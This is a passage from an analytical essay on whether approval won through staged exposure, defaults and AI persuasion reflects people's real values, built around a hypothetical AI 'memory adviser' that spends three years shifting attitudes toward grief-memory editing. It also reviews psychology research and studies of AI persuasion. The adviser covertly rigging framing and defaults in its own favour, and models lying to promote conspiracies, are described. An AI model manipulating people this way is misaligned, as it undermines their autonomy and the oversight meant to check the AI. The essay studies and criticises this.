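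The test is much weaker against objections to what the adviser proposes. Bostrom and Ord concede that it is less decisive about very large changes, such as deleting the memory of a death. The result also depends on the quantity chosen. If it is the share of bereaved patients whose memories clinics edit, it starts at zero and cannot go down. Thinking that zero is best is not always suspicious either, since zero is surely best for the share of patients whom surgeons injure by mistake. An adviser running the test could pick whichever quantity made its critics look biased. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

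The same test applies to the adviser's supporters. After three years, editing is the status quo in grief clinics. A researcher could ask the 60 who approve whether clinics should also edit memories of divorces by default, or edit fewer memories than they do now. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the adviser stopped at the right amount of editing.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. A poison in the water supply damages people's brains, so they take a permanent treatment that restores their intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave them cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for raising intelligence would be strong even if there had never been a poison. In a version about memory, a pollutant makes grief more painful, a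 permanent treatment offsets it, and the pollutant then clears. People might well welcome the milder grief that follows.

Bostrom and Ord consider the possibility that people would by then be used to the treatment, but think this is unlikely to matter much. That is plausible for intelligence but less convincing for grief, where people disagree about whether comfort with a milder version would be anything more than habit. Bostrom and Ord also mostly set aside the idea that how a result came about can make it worse. Their test can therefore expose a bias against memory editing, but it cannot show that the adviser's methods don't matter.

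### Sour grapes

Philosophers have debated whether preferences are suspect when circumstances produce them. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to the available options. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster treated this kind of adjustment as irrational because it happens without the fox's awareness. The fox does not choose to want something else, and he would still want the grapes if he could reach them.

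The fox who calls the grapes sour may have acquired a false belief about them, which someone could correct by giving him one to taste. Or his tastes may have changed, so that he would now dislike even ripe grapes. Staged exposure can also change tastes, which makes its effects harder to correct than those of a campaign of lies.

Donald Bruckner, an American philosopher, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A man who isn't good enough to be a concert pianist, and who comes to prefer teaching, need not have made a mistake. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own reflective appraisal of them. But he admits that not just any reflection is enough, and that requiring full information would be too demanding. His defence therefore depends on a satisfactory account of reflection, which the first view of acceptance lacked.

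*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preferences. This error might be especially hard to catch through reflection. For example, a widower may have said for years that he wanted to stay close to his wife, meaning that he wanted to remember her. After memory editing he says the same thing, but by closeness he now means being able to hear her name without crying. He could sincerely report that his values had not changed.

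In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are objectionable, it cannot be because the person adapted. He takes no position on whether they are objectionable. Two invented cases make his argument plausible. A woman whom the law bars from university comes to prefer staying at home, and a runner who loses a leg in an accident comes to prefer swimming. Both have adapted, but only the woman's case seems troubling, apparently because she is missing something good that she ought to have had. Some people conclude that an accepted option should be judged by whether it is good for the person, not by how she came to accept it.

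The two cases don't fully support that conclusion. The woman adapted to a law that somebody imposed on her, while the runner adapted to an accident, so the cases also differ in how the preferences came about. How a preference forms could still matter even if adaptation alone is harmless.

### Who would judge memory editing

On the fourth view, both surveys are largely irrelevant. A health ministry would look at how well patients sleep, whether they can still learn from their experiences, and how relatives such as the sister are coping. Good results would mean that the adviser helped people get over a prejudice, but if the results were bad, even 95 approvals in 100 would not excuse what the adviser did.

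But without people's approval as a guide, someone has to decide how many nights of sleep a shared memory of a brother's funeral is worth, and that person has heard the same stories as everyone else for three years. Expertise offers little protection, since Sunstein and Thaler report that doctors, like patients, respond differently to "90 per cent are alive after five years" and "10 per cent are dead".

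Moral judgements can also depend on wording. In surveys that Sunstein and Thaler describe, some answers implied that saving one life today was worth as much as saving 45 lives in a hundred years' time. But when asked another way, most people said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. An AI that drafted the questions for an ethics panel could influence the panel's verdict without speaking to any of its members.

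What is good for people may also change as they adapt. Once a man has built his life without a certain memory, getting it back might harm him, even if he would have been better off refusing the procedure. The ministry would have to choose between his earlier and later interests, much as an AI developer has to choose between earlier and later preferences.

Defenders can fairly reply that the other views also rely on judges, and that an AI might have influenced those judges too. Defenders could use measures that are hard to change with stories, such as the number of accidents and suicides, and include judges from countries where the adviser never operated. These are sensible precautions, but using foreign judges amounts to using a rough no-AI baseline.

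### Influence that nobody had to exert

The clinic had to choose some default, but nobody had to run a three-year campaign to make one acceptable. Sunstein and Thaler similarly distinguish between putting food in some order, which is unavoidable, and moving the desserts to a separate room, which is not. They are willing to defend some steps of the second kind, provided that the planner aims to make the people choosing better off and those people can easily avoid the planner's preferred option. An easy exit also gives people some protection against planners who are confused or have bad motives. Their later definition of a nudge, quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), requires that it be "easy and cheap to avoid". In his later work on manipulation, Sunstein also objected to influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect.

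A staged change can stay within these limits. Under a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to save more with each pay rise. They know from the start where the schedule is heading, and they can leave at any time. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 per cent to 11.6 per cent over three rises.

The adviser's patients never signed up for the stories. An employee who regrets joining a savings plan can stop contributing, but a patient who regrets losing a memory may not be able to get it back. Sunstein and Thaler also favour cooling-off periods for decisions people make in the heat of the moment, and the weeks after a funeral seem a good time for one.

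Defenders of the fourth view can accept all this by treating the schedule as a second proposal and judging it by its results too. Letting AI systems campaign for their own ideas could do great harm even if memory editing turned out well, because the next campaign might promote something worse. This is probably their best reply, since it lets them condemn the adviser's methods without declaring anyone's approval void. But they can no longer say that how people came to accept something doesn't matter, because a proposer's methods also have consequences.

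### When the proposer gains from acceptance

Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria director seems to care whether people eat the fruit or the cake only for their sake, but many designers have a stake in what people choose. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied for shops to call the difference between the cash and card prices a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge". Shops had to call it something, and the companies wanted the name that made paying by card feel normal.

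A proposer can gain a great deal from a series of such decisions, even if each one was unavoidable. Suppose a clinic has to settle eight details of how patients first hear about memory editing, such as which story comes first and what a blank form means. Each detail has two settings, one of which produces 5 percentage points more approval than the other. Approval is 20 per cent with all eight unfavourable settings and 60 per cent with all eight favourable ones. A designer who tossed a coin for each detail would get 40 per cent on average, and would reach 60 only once in 256 attempts. An adviser that wants approval can reach 60 every time. It can truthfully say that none of the eight decisions had a neutral answer, but that does not explain why it settled all of them in its own favour.

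Defenders reply that a proposer may profit from something good. A medicine is no less effective because its maker hoped to sell it. That is true, but regulators do not rely on the maker's word alone. If a health ministry treated the adviser the same way, the adviser could propose memory editing but could not choose the measures of success, brief the judges or set the default while they were deciding.

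## How far exposure and defaults change what people approve of

An adviser would gain little by settling every detail in its own favour if the details hardly affected anyone. Psychologists have measured such effects since the 1960s, mostly one at a time and over minutes or weeks, not years. They have usually measured how much people like something or whether they go along with it, and much less often what they think of it after reflection.

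If the memory adviser's stories and defaults change only what Marta likes and goes along with, she can discount them when she stops to think, and the test of informed reflection works fairly well. If they also change her considered judgement, the test will tend to confirm whatever the adviser arranged.

### How liking grows with exposure

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. He showed them invented "Turkish" words for about two seconds at a time, some words only once and others as many as 25 times. He then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them often than from people who had seen them rarely or never. A second experiment used Chinese-looking characters,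 which people did not have to pronounce, and the result was the same for all but one character.

Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 2 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. For someone who has already encountered a word a thousand times, ten more encounters add only 1 per cent to the total. The same reasoning helps explain why first encounters with new options, such as memory editing, matter so much.

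Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled two decades of these experiments and found a correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure therefore accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking, a moderate effect by the standards of psychology. Montoya and colleagues (2017) examined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with exposure and then falls, with a turning point that depends on the material. According to *Headlines win elections* (2023), the effect is reliable at about 10 presentations and can reverse for some kinds of material, especially at 30 or more. That study used 40 presentations to make the test hard, and still reports that fictitious news coverage changed how people voted.

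The effect of repetition also depends on how closely people pay attention. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found that when people concentrated on realistic music, their liking for it rose and then fell with repetition. When the music was incidental to what they were doing, they preferred the pieces they had heard more often. An adviser that mentioned memory editing in passing, while answering a question about insomnia, might therefore take longer to bore people than one that lectured them about it.

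Exposure does much less for things that people dislike from the start. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant smells became more pleasant, but unpleasant ones stayed just as unpleasant. If attitudes to medical procedures work the same way, repeated exposure might make memory editing more acceptable to a patient who finds it odd, but not to one who finds it horrifying.

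How often people encounter an option relative to its alternatives may matter more than how often they encounter it in total. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) compares earlier experiments in which people saw a Chinese character nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated it 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times each, but −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Those figures come from separate experiments, so other differences could explain them. But when Mrkva and Van Boven varied relative and absolute exposure independently, relative exposure increased liking and absolute exposure had no significant effect. An adviser could exploit this by talking about memory editing more often than grief counselling. A rival adviser could undo much of the effect by giving counselling equal time.

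Even the basic effect does not always appear. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a team that looked for it with faces and did not find it. The researchers suspected that people might be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone.

It is also unclear whether the effect depends on people failing to notice the exposure. Bornstein's review found stronger effects when people did not consciously recognise what they had seen, but Mrkva and Van Boven cite more recent experiments in which unnoticed exposure had a smaller effect or none. Nobody can therefore predict with much confidence whether publishing the adviser's schedule would weaken the effect.

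### Repetition, wrongdoing and truth

Repetition also softens moral judgement, though only slightly. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found, across seven experiments with 3,301 people, that participants judged a misdeed less harshly if they had already read the same description of it. To test this in daily life, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 Americans over 15 days, then asked how unethical each act was on a scale from 0 to 100 (*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*). Acts that people had already read about averaged 79.40, and new ones 80.85. Earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines had found a drop of about 3 points. *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop, from 44.2 to 42.1, when people judged how wrong it is to apply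 flattering stereotypes such as "Women are nurturing". *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) found that fake headlines seem less unethical to publish and share once people have seen them. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik and colleagues, 2025) replicated that result with a larger set of headlines.

Each further repetition has a smaller effect. In the texting experiment, condemnation fell by 0.8 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, so going from one view to 16 lowers it by about 2.2 points. If the same curve held far beyond the range Pillai and colleagues tested, a thousand views would lower it by about 5.5 points, and an act that began at 81 would still score about 75. Repetition of this kind could shift people who were nearly undecided, but it would not make an outrageous act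 acceptable.

Reflection may remove even this small effect. Repetition seems to work mainly by making people less angry, and when Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion, the effect disappeared. This is some of the best evidence for the view that acceptance counts if it survives reflection, because a simple instruction was enough to correct the influence. But the anger may have been a proper response to the wrong, in which case people who set it aside were ignoring something relevant.

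Changes in belief may be harder to correct. In the texting experiment, repetition raised the average truth rating of false headlines from 47 to 51 out of 100, a larger change than it produced in moral condemnation. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that a single earlier encounter made sceptical claims seem truer even to people who accept climate science. A woman who reflects carefully on memory editing will start from what she takes to be the facts. If some of them seem true only because she has heard them often, reasoning more carefully from them will not reveal the problem.

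The adviser's stories also have content, unlike an invented Turkish word. In *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* (2026), people read an article every day for two weeks. Those who read favourable articles about dietary supplements came to think better of supplements, and those who read critical articles came to think worse of them. A control group that read about other things did not change. Familiarity alone should have raised liking in both groups that read about supplements, so the content must have outweighed it. People's initial attitudes did not detectably alter the effect. Measures of their implicit attitudes, meaning their automatic associations, stayed the same.

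This study is closer to the memory adviser than the experiments with nonsense words are, but it also shows why a change of opinion is hard to interpret, since the readers may have learned something about supplements or absorbed a one-sided selection of information. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) likewise reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. This is consistent with the diminishing effect of repeated headlines, because another biased article can add a new argument, which a repeated headline cannot.

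### How much defaults change

Defaults seem to have larger effects than exposure, but more on what people end up with than on what they think. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. The effect varied widely and tended to be stronger when people read the default as a recommendation or felt they already had the option. A grief clinic's default could easily look like medical advice, so some patients might accept it because they reasonably trust the clinic, rather than because they cannot face filling out a form.

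Mertens and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults, and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers publish successes more readily than failures, which inflates such averages. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this publication bias, the average fell to 0.04, and the uncertainty range included zero. They also found that effects varied widely between nudges, so some nudges may still work. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults.

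Trials outside universities also suggest modest effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared academic papers with the complete records of two large American nudge units, which run such trials for governments. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the papers and 1.4 in the units' trials. Publication bias explained much of the gap. The units rarely used defaults, though, so the comparison is better evidence about letters and reminders than about clinics' forms.

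Applying each effect to the memory adviser's first survey gives a rough sense of its size. Suppose people's attitudes follow a bell curve and the 20% with the most favorable attitudes approve. Each effect then shifts the whole curve by the stated number of standard deviations. A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a shift of about 0.54 standard deviations.

| Measured effect | Shift in standard deviations | Approvals in 100, starting from 20 |
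|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure, Bornstein | 0.54 | 38 |
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 44 |
| Nudges of all kinds, Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 34 |
| The same nudges after correction, Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 21 |
| Shift needed to reach the second survey's result | 1.09 | 60 |

No single average in the table is large enough to produce 60 approvals. The averages for exposure and defaults would be enough if added together, but nobody has shown that the two effects add up. The exposure average also comes largely from things that nobody had a reason to care about, and the defaults average measures uptake, which can rise without any change in approval.

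In an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein (2003), 42 per cent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent when they had to opt out. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. The opt-out result was therefore close to what people chose for themselves, while the opt-in result understated their willingness to donate. A large gap between two defaults shows that many people are not actively choosing, but finding out which default misrepresents them requires a comparison with what people choose when there is no default.

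### When people know about the default

Telling people about a default seems to do little to weaken it. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The default was care that prolongs life on some forms and care that keeps a patient comfortable on others. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

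Halpern and colleagues (2013) had already tested defaults with seriously ill patients completing real advance directives. When the form defaulted to comfort, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 61 per cent when there was no default and 43 per cent when the form defaulted to prolonging life. Very few patients changed their choice when the researchers later explained what they had done.

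Bruns and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment on donations to climate protection. A default amount raised contributions, even when the researchers told participants that it might influence them, what its purpose was, or both.

These results suggest that the adviser's schedule would work about as well published as secret, at least for its last step, which counts against relying on disclosure as a safeguard. It is harder to say whether they also count against the resulting acceptance. Patients who kept their choice after learning about the default might have endorsed it. They might equally have had no strong preference, which is how Halpern and colleagues interpreted their results, or have thought it too much trouble to reconsider. A patient with no strong preference gives an AI little evidence of what she values, even though nobody deceived her.

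### Approval of what already exists

A default that stays in place long enough becomes normal practice, and people tend to think better of a thing merely because it exists. Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and a colleague called this the existence bias in a 2009 paper. In experiments published in 2010, the same team found that people also favour older practices. Students preferred an existing university requirement to an alternative, and preferred it more strongly when they believed it was older. People also rated acupuncture more favourably when the researchers described it as older.

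Some of this is sensible, since a treatment that has lasted for centuries may have survived because it works. But the effect also appeared with paintings and the taste of food, where age is much weaker evidence of quality. It extends to serious moral questions too. Crandall and colleagues (2009) found that Americans were more willing to support torture in interrogations when they read that it was a long-standing practice than when they read that it was new.

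Kristin Laurin (2018) studied how people respond when a change takes effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably just after it began than shortly before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers remembered doing less of their smoking in those places. Americans also rated Donald Trump more favourably just after his 2017 inauguration than just before.

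In each case people had known what was coming, so the announcement alone could not explain the change. They also had hardly any time to learn from experience, unlike residents who live through a months-long trial of a congestion charge. Laurin explains this by suggesting that people rationalize a situation once it becomes part of their present lives, because doing so makes it easier to live with. If so, approval might rise the day grief clinics adopt the new default, before any patient has gone through the procedure.

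That would be a problem for a health ministry that planned to introduce memory editing and then ask people what they thought of it. Answers in the first month would probably reflect some rationalization, and later answers might too, since the studies do not show how long the effect lasts. But the changes in approval were modest, and unpopular laws often remain unpopular, so taking effect is not generally enough for a law to win people over.

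### From small requests to large ones

The adviser moved in stages instead of repeating one proposal and waiting. The classic study of this approach is by Freedman and Fraser (1966), who asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. About 17 per cent of those asked without any earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those whom the researchers had first asked to display a three-inch sign about safe driving.

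Later results were much weaker. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled the research on this foot-in-the-door technique and found a weak effect overall, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the opposite direction. Dillard and colleagues (1984) also found small average effects. A common explanation for the technique is that people who agree to the small request infer that they must care about the cause. That would be a change of attitude, but these studies count whether people say yes, and a person can put up a sign because refusing is embarrassing.

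Gino and Bazerman (2009) came closer to testing whether gradual change wins approval. Participants audited another person's estimates of the money in a jar, which that person had a reason to inflate. They approved inflated estimates more often when the inflation grew slowly than when it appeared in one jump. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had falsified data in other papers, which she denies. The result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it heavily.

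Other evidence suggests that people notice when things get worse. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, ran seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged pairs of bad acts. Those who judged the milder act first readily condemned the worse one more strongly, while those who began with the worse act often condemned the milder one just as harshly, apparently because going easier on it might look like making excuses. Starting with a mild case therefore did not lead people to accept a serious one. But they judged the two acts in close succession, whereas a schedule of gradual changes can leave a year between steps, and by then few people will compare them.

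Research has also looked at people's own conduct, where small wrongs can lead to larger ones. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (2025) examines how satisfaction with pay may affect whether this escalation disappears, so it is not inevitable. A patient who consents to the editing of one memory and then of a worse one might be escalating in a similar way, but a member of the public who only answers surveys is not bound by her last answer.

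### A model of acceptance in steps

A simple illustrative model, not taken from any of these experiments, shows what would have to be true for a schedule of proposals to take people a long way. Each version of a proposal is placed on a line by its distance from what a person now considers normal, which is at 0. She accepts anything up to 1 unit beyond her norm and rejects anything farther. The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland called this kind of range the latitude of acceptance. After she accepts a proposal, her norm moves halfway towards it.

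Suppose the adviser wants her to accept a proposal at 5. If it asks outright, she refuses. If it first proposes something at 1, she accepts and her norm moves to ½, so she will now accept a proposal at 1½. Each step lets the next go half a unit farther. After eight steps her norm is at 4, so she accepts the proposal at 5 on the ninth.

Now suppose her norm can never drift more than 2 units from where it started. The first five steps go as before, but she will never accept anything beyond 3, however patient the adviser is.

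| Step | Farthest acceptable proposal, no limit on drift | Farthest acceptable proposal, drift limited to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 |

Someone who watched only the first five steps could not tell which kind of person she was. This is a problem for anyone who concludes from a brief test that a schedule is harmless.

On balance, the experiments suggest that exposure can change approval only so far. Unpleasant smells did not become pleasant, too much exposure often reduced liking, and people who had read about a misdeed up to 16 times still condemned it almost as strongly as before. But this evidence for a limit is weak, because nearly all of those experiments presented the same thing repeatedly, whereas each step in the model is a new proposal close to a norm that has just moved. We can't infer from the diminishing returns of repeating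 one headline that returns also diminish over a series of different proposals.

History offers some support for the other assumption, since societies have come to accept practices, such as cremation, that many of their members once found appalling. But those changes took generations. People argued about the practices and saw the results, and as older people died, their children started from different norms. These cases therefore don't show how much one person's views can change in three years.

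Norms might also stop shifting because they slip back between steps, and the adviser could influence this limit. Suppose that before each new proposal her norm returns a fifth of the way to its starting point. It then climbs towards 2 but never reaches it, so she never accepts even a proposal at 3. If it returns only a twentieth of the way, it can climb almost to 9½, and she accepts the proposal at 5 as the twelfth step. An adviser that speaks to her every day gives her norm much less time to slip back than a campaign that reaches her once a year. Pillai and colleagues found that moral judgement could stay softened for at least a day after people last read a headline, but they tested nothing close to three years of daily conversation.

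## What experiments with AI systems have found

Trials in which people talk to an AI system repeatedly have lasted only days or weeks. They are still the closest evidence on staged exposure by an AI, because researchers kept exposing the same people to one system and then measured what those people thought or wanted.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without announcing that it meant to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open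 conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

If attitudes to memory editing follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would raise the memory adviser's approvals from 20 in 100 to 21. Reaching 60 would take a shift of 1.09. Even if the adviser kept gaining at Kalla's rate for three years and none of the gain faded, the total shift would be about 0.66, which would raise approvals to 43. Survey answers can move further than a bell curve predicts, though. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves at most 14 people in 100 across the line between yes and no, but Kalla's open conversation moved 21, probably because many people were already close to that line.

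It is also unclear why the average shift was small. Perhaps every user moved very slightly, which would mean that hidden argument hardly works. Or perhaps one user in ten moved as far as people did in the open conversation, and the policy rarely came up with the other nine. In that case, the chatbot mainly lacked chances to argue for the policy. The memory adviser creates its own chances by bringing its stories into conversations about something else.

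### Wanting an AI more while enjoying it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people keep talking to an AI that tries to befriend them. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation with one. Some participants discussed emotional subjects and others discussed politics.

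After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and partly because people had grown to like the cold ones better, by about 0.19 points a session. This growing liking for the cold versions resembles a mere exposure effect, though people may also have learned how to get more out of them.

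Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Each week they reported more sadness when their conversations ended, and the increase was slightly steeper with warmer versions, yet they felt less and less understood. Those who had talked to the warm versions became more inclined to seek AI companionship, although four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

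Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction. This weakens the case for treating demand as evidence of endorsement. Someone who notices that she enjoys an AI companion less each week but wants it more resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Researchers who asked only whether she wanted to keep the service would count her as satisfied.

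Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the rise may partly have been a reaction to the coming loss. People liked the moderately warm versions most and grew most attached to them, while the warmest versions put some people off. An AI therefore can't gain more acceptance for its proposals just by being warmer, but one that could adjust its own warmth might well find the level that works best.

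### Choosing an AI after talking to one

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether people come to accept an AI they did not ask for. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then paired them at random with one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI as better company than a human only if they had said they preferred an AI. But regardless of their initial preference, people who talked to the AI were more likely to choose an AI for next time (70.1 per cent) than people who talked to a human (45.5 per cent).

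Most of that gap seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and found it less awkward than they had feared. They rated human listeners as much less judgmental after the conversation than before it. About 62 per cent of this group had preferred an AI beforehand, and that share fell by 17 percentage points. In the group that talked to an AI for five minutes, about 68 per cent had already preferred one, and the share moved by only 2 or 3 points. The questions before and after differed slightly in wording. A health ministry could use this result by having patients who hear about memory editing also spend an hour with a grief counsellor, which may undo a good deal of what the adviser has done.

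In a longer study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They told some to discuss personal matters and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

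| Conversations | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of daily contact with an AI made no difference to people who discussed only impersonal things with it, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the change in the other groups. Those groups may have learned that the AI was better at personal conversation than they had thought. The five-minute experiments support this reading. After talking to the AI, people who had wanted a human believed it could give about as much emotional support as people who had wanted the AI had expected beforehand. A defender of the reflective view could accept this belief as a reason, at least if it is true.

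But the size of the change was only loosely related to the amount of personal talk. Fewer than one in ten conversations in the open-ended group were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43 per cent in the personal group, yet the two groups shifted by similar amounts. People who shared more problems, or whose AI more often validated their feelings, were more likely to choose an AI at the end, but they may have been warming to it anyway.

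The groups also differed more at the start than one would expect. The 11-point gap between 31.6 and 20.2 per cent is wide for randomly assigned groups of this size. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and those who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in another. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, which helps but can't correct for a difference in how ready people were to change. They also point out that they recorded what people said they would do, not whom those people later turned to.

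### What people come to think is acceptable

The memory adviser aims to get people to approve of a practice for everyone, which is different from wanting it for themselves. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), measured something close to this. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for advice about their relationships. One group's model had no information about them, another's had a record of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in.

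Before and after the five days, people rated how acceptable it is for anyone to turn to chatbots for different purposes. Acceptance rose most, by 0.74 scale points, for telling a chatbot intimate things, which these people had just been encouraged to do every day. It rose by 0.47 points for friendship, 0.45 for care and 0.17 for seeking advice. Acceptance of seeking advice may have risen least because most of them already thought it was fine.

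Personalization did not speed this up. People whose model had some information about them ended up slightly less accepting of advice from chatbots than people whose model had none. If the same is true of memory editing, the adviser would not need much information about Marta to change her view of what is normal.

This is the result that most resembles the adviser's two surveys, and it has the same weakness. Every group talked to an AI, so Akbulut and colleagues had no group that only answered the questions twice, five days apart. Some people may have become more favourable because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Although a no-AI baseline is hard to define for a whole society, it would have been easy to include in this experiment.

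### Moral judgements and value priorities

Two smaller experiments come closer to morality. Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes a study by Teng and colleagues in which 53 people judged various moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them, half with a chatbot that tried to change their minds and half with one that did not. Their judgements moved in the direction the persuasive chatbot wanted, and the change was larger two weeks later. People found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they do not seem to have noticed which one was trying to persuade them. With only 53 people, the growth over two weeks could easily be chance, but if a larger experiment confirmed it, it would matter a great deal for staged exposure, because an adviser could introduce an idea and wait.

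In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Three groups first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A fourth group read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI.

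A shift that fades this quickly can't build up into a new set of values, but it could still affect a decision. A bereaved man who talks to the adviser for ten minutes and then signs the clinic's form decides while the shift is strongest, and so does someone who answers a survey at the end of a conversation. Rahman and colleagues also found that people's opinions of the model did not predict how far their priorities moved, so asking patients whether they felt influenced would be a poor check.

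### What a single conversation can do

There is much more evidence on one-off persuasion, and the effects are larger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. An AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

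The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can supply quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments that fit this explanation. Chatbots shifted supporters of Donald Trump by almost 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10, but they were far less persuasive when they had to argue without facts.

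Persuasion by facts is more favorable to the reflective view than persuasion by repetition, because a person can examine a factual claim, but the claim may be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory, just as other models could lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

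A later correction reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. So acceptance based on false claims can fail the reflective test in practice as well as in theory. The memory adviser is a harder case because its stories are true, so there is nothing to correct.

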